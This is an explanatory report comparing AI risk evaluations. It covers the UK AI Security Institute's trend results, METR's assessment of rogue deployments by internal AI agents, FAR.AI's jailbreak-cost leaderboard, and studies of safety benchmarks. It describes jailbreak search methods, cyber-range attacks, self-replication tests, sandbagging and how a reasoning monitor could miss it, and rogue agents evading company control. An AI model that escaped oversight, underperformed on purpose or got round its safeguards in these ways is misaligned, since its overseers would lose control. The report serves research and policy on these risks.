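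## Trend reports without a single score: the UK AI Security Institute and METR

Shanghai AI Lab judges each area separately but still turns most of its test results into a safety score from 0 to 1. AISI leaves its results in their original units. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. The report covers cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and loss of control separately, without combining them into one score.

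Before its first Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that officials want to use the published report to inform policy and guide their work with developers. For those purposes, the pace of the whole field matters more than a ranking, and AISI does not label the models or companies in its results.

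### How AISI grades tasks and draws its lines

AISI sorts cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to complete them. The lowest level suits a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with little or no security training. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of professional experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks at least ten. These levels make results understandable to readers who don't know benchmarks such as Cybench. But they describe difficulty for people, and models fail at some things that people do quickly, so a model that solves half of the apprentice tasks could not necessarily do half of an apprentice's job.

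In chemistry and biology, AISI compares models with people who hold PhDs or have equivalent experience. It uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry, so a model that does 60 per cent better than the biologists in relative terms gets about 61 per cent right.

AISI normally runs each task ten times per model and averages the success rates. It estimates the uncertainty from how much the rates differ between tasks. If a model always solves 50 tasks out of 100 and never solves the others, the standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of 100, or 5 percentage points. Reducing that error would require more tasks, since even a thousand runs of each task would leave it unchanged.

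The charts show each average at the model's release date. AISI draws a separate line for the cumulative maximum at each difficulty level or type of task, so different models may lead on different lines. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date. This introduces a small bias, because if the later version was better, the early points are too high and progress since then looks slower than it was.

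### The main figures in 2025

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions, against experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | 42% |
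| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level cyber tasks. Longer attacks were still difficult for models. In a simulated network with nine flags to find, they found the first increasingly often, but their success rates on the second and third remained low.

A model's measured ability depends partly on how much work the tester puts in. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold (the tools and instructions around a model) of one leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 points. With the better scaffold, the model also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens (fragments of words) as before to reach a success rate of 25 per cent. AISI doesn't always put this much work into a model, and it acknowledges that it may be underestimating what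 models can do.

The chemistry and biology results include a measurement of uplift, which the indices of Concordia AI and the Center for AI Safety lack. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as probability. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the result would imply about 34 per cent in the AI group, with a range of 24 to 47 per cent.

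Writing a protocol is only part of the work, and AISI verified only selected protocols in a laboratory. It reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but gives no success rate. Models also beat the experts at troubleshooting, the best model by almost 90 per cent. The models still struggled to design plasmids (small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

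For loss of control, AISI tests what models can do, whereas Concordia AI's only named test in this domain, MASK, measures honesty. AISI's self-replication tasks cover steps a model would need to copy itself to other machines. Models were much better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones. The tasks are simplified, so a 60 per cent success rate does not mean that a model would manage the whole sequence undetected. AISI also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were underperforming on purpose and found none. However, it relied on an automated monitor that reads what models write, which could miss a model that underperformed without writing down its intention.

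### Safeguards in hours of work

AISI measures safeguards mainly by how long a specialist needs to defeat them. In one comparison, it looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI eventually defeated the safeguards of both, as it has with every system it has tested.

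The time needed to break a model's safeguards can show differences that refusal rates miss. Two models that each refuse 99 per cent of a fixed list of requests would look equally safe by that measure, even if one took minutes to break and the other a working day. But the 40-fold difference comes from a single pair of systems and concerns biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI warns that progress in safeguards can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and requests one measures. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and progress was more limited for open-weight models.

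AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with the success rate of attacks on them in a public competition that it studied with Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

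### The cyber trend in 2026

AISI promised regular editions of the Trends Report, but its home page did not feature a second one in October 2026. It has published its cyber updates separately. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, is the most useful of these for following the trend.

AISI tracks the trend with time horizons, a method from the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and used estimates for the rest. In this update, it set the probability at 80 per cent and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

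In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks.

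Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview came out roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

It is hard to tell how far above the trend the two models were, because the test had few tasks they could not solve. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but results under it understate what the new ones can do with more tokens. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

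AISI saw the same jump on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rates could be from about 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview and from 7 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5, so the results don't establish which model is the better attacker. Mythos Preview also completed the second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

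Both ranges give the model initial access and have no active defences. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports AISI's view that cyber attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers cannot prevent them just by leaving hacking out of training.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route in. It published the results on December 1, 2026, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The table combines run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

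| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI underestimated the next generation despite having tested more models than almost anyone outside the developers.

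The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That is reasonable as a claim about the models, since a bigger budget or a human guide might get more out of them, but they might do worse against a real company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

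Open-weight models follow the same trend with a delay. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models have horizons 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those of the best open-weight models. A hacking skill that AISI finds in a closed model is therefore likely to appear in a model anyone can download within about half a year.

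### METR's written judgment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in the spring of 2026, presents its assessment as a written argument. It covers AI agents that companies use internally, for example to write code. It examines whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going when the company tried to stop it.

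Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information on how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

METR organised the evidence under means (what the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might attempt something harmful) and opportunity (whether the attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). The evidence on means included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). On motive, METR put little weight on benchmarks of how often models misbehave, which make up nearly all of the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index.

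METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR assessed companies instead of single models, and it considers such periodic assessments much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than a review at public release. A developer may use a model internally well before releasing it, and the model's opportunity to do harm depends on the company's monitoring and security. Concordia AI and the Center for AI Safety can score only models they can access, and their benchmarks don't cover how a company supervises its own agents.

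The companies had considerable influence over what readers learned. Any of them could have left without public notice before approving its confidential information, so readers can't infer much from a company's absence. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements.

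### The case for and against leaving the parts separate

AISI reports its results in hours of expert work, success rates and multiples of expert performance. To combine them into one score, it would have to decide how many extra hours needed to jailbreak a model offset a given gain in hacking skill, which is a value judgment like the weights in any composite. It would also have to decide which models' results to combine, because the best cyber score and the best biology score may belong to different models, and their sum would then not describe any existing system.

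Separate measures are also easier to replace. Once models could solve nearly all of AISI's cyber tasks, it could switch to harder cyber ranges without affecting its biology results. The switch still makes its cyber results somewhat harder to compare over time. AISI can express the trend up to early 2026 as a doubling time, but the Zero Energy range gives only a success rate on one network that no model had attempted before.

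Unlike an average of the three parts, a written judgment can also show which part is limiting the risk. In METR's assessment it was means, because the agents could not yet make a rogue deployment robust. A company that accepts this assessment should expect that protection to weaken as its models improve, and should invest in monitoring before it does.

Readers usually want to know whether the risk went up, and AISI's separate results often don't show this. Models got much better at helping people with biology, while the best-defended systems became far harder to jailbreak. The risk of misuse could have risen or fallen, depending on how one weighs the two changes. A minister who reads the report will have to weigh them, probably without writing down how, whereas critics can at least test an index maker's published formula.

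Choosing which results to publish also gives them weight. AISI has followed cyber closely through 2026, so its cyber figures are much more recent than the Trends Report's figures for chemistry and biology. A reader could easily conclude that the danger is growing fastest in cyber, when cyber may only be the area AISI reports on most often. The press is selective too. Engadget's headline gave GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest Zero Energy run, just over five hours, although the median run took about three times as long. A fixed index would require its maker to report the same tests every time, including those whose results had not changed.

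Accountability is a separate problem, because AISI names no developers in the Trends Report and METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. If a basic jailbreak defeats a developer's safeguards, the Trends Report can describe the failure without customers learning whose model it was. Testers who rely on access to unreleased models may have to accept this, but it is possible to report results separately and still name the models. The Center for AI Safety publishes all six of its test results by model name, next to the average.

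## FAR.AI's leaderboard of what it costs to defeat safeguards

On July 29, 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched the AI Security Leaderboard. It names each model and estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for it. AISI measures the strength of safeguards in hours of expert work and does not name the models. The dollar figure covers only the safeguard half of risk.

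### How the test works

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The tests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber), with 72 harmful requests in each. Half are narrow technical requests with little legitimate use, which outside experts reviewed. The other half state their harmful purpose openly.

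The team built 1,500 attacks by combining 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them public. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. Every attack follows a fixed script regardless of the model's answers.

To save money, the team tested the attacks in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If the attack succeeded on at least half, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

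An AI model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the items on a checklist of harmful content. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader. It reported a success where there was none 2.3 per cent of the time, and it missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes.

The missed successes matter because an attack must score 75 per cent to count. At the average miss rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76 and only just pass. In biology the grader missed a third, so the same attack would score about 67 and fail. A very effective attack probably produces clearer answers that the grader misses less often, but the counts are still likely to be too low, especially in biology. The two models with the best results probably did not benefit much from this, because staff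 found no successes when they checked 200 random attempts against the models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### The results

| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
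| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of defeating Grok's safeguards in the cyber domain alone at $24. It also claims that a $58 attack worked on Grok in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

On Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46 and 2 per cent. The average costs come from the random search, so someone who knows which techniques to combine could expect to pay much less.

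FAR.AI also tested some older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Grok 4.5 had no expert-built jailbreaks in biology, down from ten for Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

### Turning effort into dollars

The average cost is the money FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found. It implies total spending of about $3,700 for the random search on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The average is easy to understand, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten versions of the same trick count as ten successes.

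Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second estimate for an attacker who tries the attacks one at a time in random order. The attacker tests each attack on eight requests, tries it on about 95 more if it looks promising, and stops at the first attack that proves reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that each test costs 10 cents, one attack in 100 works, and 5 per cent of all attacks pass the eight-request check. The attacker then runs an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 tests per attack and goes through about 100 attacks, which costs about $128. The estimate goes up if the working attacks closely resemble each other, because they are then concentrated in a small part of the search space.

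Excluding biology, this estimate puts the cost of a jailbreak between $102 and $206 on Grok and between $307 and $581 on Gemini. Cyber is Grok's most expensive domain of the four by this method, but its cheapest by the simple average. One possible reason is that the second method gives less credit to jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other or barely meet the threshold, and Grok may have had many of these in cyber.

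The dollar amounts also depend on how the hypothetical attacker is assumed to work. Without the cheap first check, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried. The leaderboard therefore supports the claim that Grok was easier to break than Gemini much better than it supports the $24 estimate for jailbreaking Grok's cyber safeguards.

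### What "over $14,200" means

The $14,200 FAR.AI reports for each of the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound on the cost of defeating their safeguards, not the amount it spent trying. If 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a large pool all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 in the pool would work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need more than 333 tries on average, and FAR.AI converts a number like this into dollars.

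The bound depends on both the model and how much FAR.AI tested it. If FAR.AI ran ten times as many attacks and they all failed, the bound would be about ten times as high, although the model would be no safer. Grok and Gemini both have a bound of "over $14,200" in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either.

This also affects the claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold. The $14,200 figure is 245 times Grok's $58 but only 51 times Gemini's $278. With the medians from the second estimate, the ratios are 87 and 36, and without the first check they are 15 and 4. All of these ratios are minimums because the real cost for Claude and GPT could be far higher, so the ranking is solid but the size of the gap is unknown.

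The bound applies only to fixed attacks built from these techniques. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, though such attacks are more powerful and more expensive to develop. AISI has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested, so Fable 5 and Sol very probably have universal jailbreaks that this search could not find. The price is also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

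FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbroken models can become less competent, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models improve. Like a refusal rate, the dollar figure does not reflect how often a model refuses harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another public ranking, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports scores for both.

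### Why refusal rates miss the difference

FAR.AI also sent each of the 360 requests to each model ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. Sol and Gemini each failed on one request, giving both a refusal rate of 99.7 per cent, but finding a jailbreak cost at least 51 times as much for Sol as for Gemini. Fable 5 refused every request and Grok refused 95.8 per cent, but their jailbreak costs differed by a factor of at least 245.

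A plain harmful request mostly tests whether the developer has trained the model to refuse, and all four developers had done so. A jailbreak gets around this training, and the result then depends on what other protection there is. If an attack has a one in ten chance of getting past each layer of protection, one attack in ten succeeds against a model with one layer, and one in 1,000 succeeds against a model with three independent layers. Finding a working attack on the second model takes a hundred times as many tries, though both models could still refuse nearly every plain request. Real layers often fail together, which makes the difference smaller.

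The next table compares the second cost estimate with the share of plain requests that the company's systems rejected before the model began to answer. Each share is an average across the two sets of requests.

| Domain | Gemini: rejected early | Gemini: cost | Grok: rejected early | Grok: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
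| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Google and xAI rejected most requests early only in biology, which was also the only domain where their safeguards held. This suggests that both companies know how to build such protection but have not extended it to other domains. Other defences can work too, since Sol's safeguards held in chemistry with only 1 per cent of requests rejected early.

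Models also rank differently in other tests when attackers persist. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and over several turns. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 per cent on single prompts to 73 per cent over several turns, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits to nearly 25 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate over several turns, about 8 per cent.

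Cisco also found that turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. In its first stage, FAR.AI ran Fable 5 and Sol at medium reasoning and the other two models at high. If reasoning helps other models in the same way, the lower setting made Fable 5 and Sol, the two strongest models, easier to break, but they still withstood the attacks.

### Open-weight models

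FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first version of the leaderboard. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI has broken, within a few hours, every leading open-weight model it tested. FAR.AI plans to add a section on these models once it has worked out a fair standard for them.

Defeating the safeguards on an open-weight model costs so little because the attacker controls the whole system. They can leave out the filters and try as often as they like, whereas each attempt on a closed model costs money and has to pass filters on the developer's servers. Once one person has retrained an open-weight model and shared the altered copy, everyone else pays only for the computing power to run it.

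For FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro to draft the harmful requests and write the sample answers behind the checklists. They used open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused to.

A ranking by cost would put nearly all open-weight models close to zero, making them hard to tell apart. The time and money needed to retrain a model, or the dangerous knowledge it lacks, might be more useful measures. Free alternatives also limit the benefit of making a closed model's safeguards expensive to defeat. Given the lag AISI measured in cyber skills, strong safeguards on a closed model may delay a patient hacker by only about half a year.

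### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with the leaderboard. Under the standard, developers should protect frontier models well enough that no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds in the test can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers have described publicly and already use, so a model that fails has weaknesses its developer could have avoided. A model may pass and still be insecure.

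The defences FAR.AI recommends include monitors that read the model's reasoning, monitors that track its internal signals, and separate filters for inputs and outputs. It also advises developers to train models to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and to test combinations of jailbreaks instead of single ones. In its launch post, FAR.AI calls every weakness it found fixable. That may be right, but the fixes could be slow, since Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards to more than a year of work.

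The 75 per cent bar makes the standard lenient. An attack that works on 70 per cent of requests does not count as universal, and neither does a jailbreak that works only for the one question an attacker cares about, though either would serve most attackers well. The standard also compares companies with current industry practice, so it can show that a company lags behind its rivals but not that the leaders are safe enough.

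FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, also responds to the lack of an agreed way to judge or compare safeguards, and makes seven recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale grades a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. FAR.AI's price mainly reflects how easy a jailbreak is to find. The Forum gives most weight to added capability, so a jailbreak that provides nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere rates low even if it costs almost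 nothing to find.

### After the launch

FAR.AI sent its full findings to all four companies before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their models. Neither the report nor the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), mentions any replies or fixes. In the interview, Gleave says that one developer answered a serious finding with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of result as its top priority. He does not name either developer.

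FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. All four companies have since released newer models, which the July figures do not cover. The best hint of progress at xAI comes from a separate index run by F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, as in FAR.AI's results. A later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third with 93.31 points, less than five points behind the leader. The index uses different attacks, so Grok 4.7 could still fail FAR.AI's test.

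Google has made progress against prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon had the best result in Gray Swan's December figures, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies but pays for its public evaluations itself. FAR.AI measured a different problem, and a model that resists hidden instructions in a web page may still help a user who asks for a weapon in the right way. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken when attackers persist.

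## Whether the scores track real risk

An index works as a warning only if models with worse scores are more dangerous outside the tests. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check this against. The evidence comes instead from comparisons between the indices, studies of the benchmarks, a laboratory trial with novices, and security incidents in 2026.

### Agreement between the indices

If index makers with different methods rank the models similarly, the ranking is unlikely to come from the quirks of one method. The table below shows how four index makers ranked five model families. The last column ranks the companies behind the models.

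| Family | Concordia AI, 2025 Q3 | Center for AI Safety, May 2026 (of 8) | FAR.AI, July 2026 (of 4) | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Low risk in all domains | 1st | Joint 1st | 1st |
| GPT | Low risk in all domains | 2nd | Joint 1st | 2nd |
| Gemini | No trend described | 6th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Grok | Sharp rise in loss of control | 3rd | 4th | 7th |
| DeepSeek | Rose, then fell in three domains | 7th | Not tested | 8th or 9th |

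All four indices put Claude and GPT at the top, and the Beijing institute's ForesightSafety Bench gives roughly the same result. Two of these five come from Chinese organisations, which have no obvious reason to favour American companies. The tests also cover several generations of models. These two families therefore probably do lead, at least in the kinds of behaviour the index makers test.

Below them, the order differs between evaluators. The Center for AI Safety ranked Grok third of eight, while FAR.AI ranked it last of four. The company grades also change a lot between editions. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta climbed from sixth to fourth.

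A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one list reverses the other. For the eight companies in both the Center's list and the Future of Life Institute's, the correlation is between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the order of two pairs of low-ranked companies. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, it drops to between 0.37 and 0.49. The two lists differ on whether Gemini is riskier than Grok.

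The indices measure different things, so a reader can't treat any of them as a ranking of risk in general. FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking models, the Center averaged scores for six kinds of misbehaviour, and the Future of Life Institute mostly graded company policy. They also tested different versions of Grok.

### Shared ingredients

The agreement at the top would mean more if the indices were independent. Concordia AI, the Center for AI Safety and Shanghai AI Lab all use the honesty test MASK, which the Center helped create. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab also share Cybench, BioLP-bench and SOSBench, and wrote a framework together. If a model's MASK score is misleading, all three indices will repeat the error, and readers may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

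The company grades use some of the same inputs. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include the Center's benchmarks, two benchmarks from Stanford University, and TrustLLM. Its experts have included Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the institute that made ForesightSafety Bench. These links are weak, since benchmarks are a small part of the company grades. FAR.AI's leaderboard is the most independent check on Claude and GPT, because FAR.AI wrote its own harmful requests.

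Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined what happens when the component benchmarks differ. They ran several agent-safety benchmarks with the official code on models from 2024 and 2025, and 18 models completed three of them. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. InjecAgent measures whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if a stored record of an agent's actions is unsafe. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

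| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the second-worst InjecAgent score. Its AgentHarm score may be good partly because the model is weak, since a harmful task counts as safe if the agent tries it and fails. A developer who picked a model by one of these scores could easily choose one that does poorly on another.

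Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable a comparison of a few models can be. Across seven models, higher scores on R-Judge seemed to go with lower scores on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The Center had complete results for only seven models in May 2026, and FAR.AI's first leaderboard has four, so any pattern below the top places could easily disappear as they add models.

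Tests of the same behaviour did agree. After an adjustment for general knowledge, models' AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with their resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT prompts. The correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues varied which developers they included, so the link is probably real but its size is uncertain. The link gives some support to the misuse side of the indices, where Concordia AI also uses StrongREJECT.

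Wang and colleagues did not evaluate dashboards that combine several scores. Their results could support such a dashboard, because if each benchmark covers a different weakness, several together cover more. But broader coverage doesn't settle what the average of several unrelated scores means.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

The oldest objection is that many safety tests actually measure ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known version of this argument in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single component that explained the most variation in the scores, about 71 per cent. They used this component as a capabilities score and calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

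Scores on ETHICS, a test of whether models recognise ordinary moral considerations, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability. That is about as high as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The correlation for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 0.81. A developer could therefore raise these safety scores just by training a bigger model.

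If safety scores rise with general ability, a more capable model would look safer in a risk index. Suppose a developer's new model has a capability score of 80 instead of 60, and its safety score rises from 60 to 75 only because it understands the test questions better. If the index multiplies capability by the safety shortfall (100 minus the safety score, as a percentage), it falls from 24 to 20, even though nobody did any safety work and the model is more capable overall, including at attacks.

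Ren and colleagues themselves found that the objection does not apply equally to all tests. On Machiavelli, the set of text games that the Center later put into its Risk Index, the correlation with capability was −0.50, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Growing ability should have worsened scores on this test, so it does not easily explain the large improvement between autumn 2025 and May 2026.

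The formula matters as much as the topic. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, while a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. The Center's overconfidence test resembles the second measure, so the objection still applies to it, but less than its subject suggests.

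Later studies have not found one general relationship between capability and safety.

| Study | What the safety measure covers | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 2024 | Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Ren and colleagues, 2024 | Conduct in text games (Machiavelli) | −0.50 |
| PropensityBench, 2025 | Tendency towards dangerous behaviour | about 0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 for 21 models, 0.34 for 41 |
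| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | −0.44 for 21 models, −0.16 for 40 |
| LPS-Bench, 2026 | Safe planning in long computer tasks | positive |

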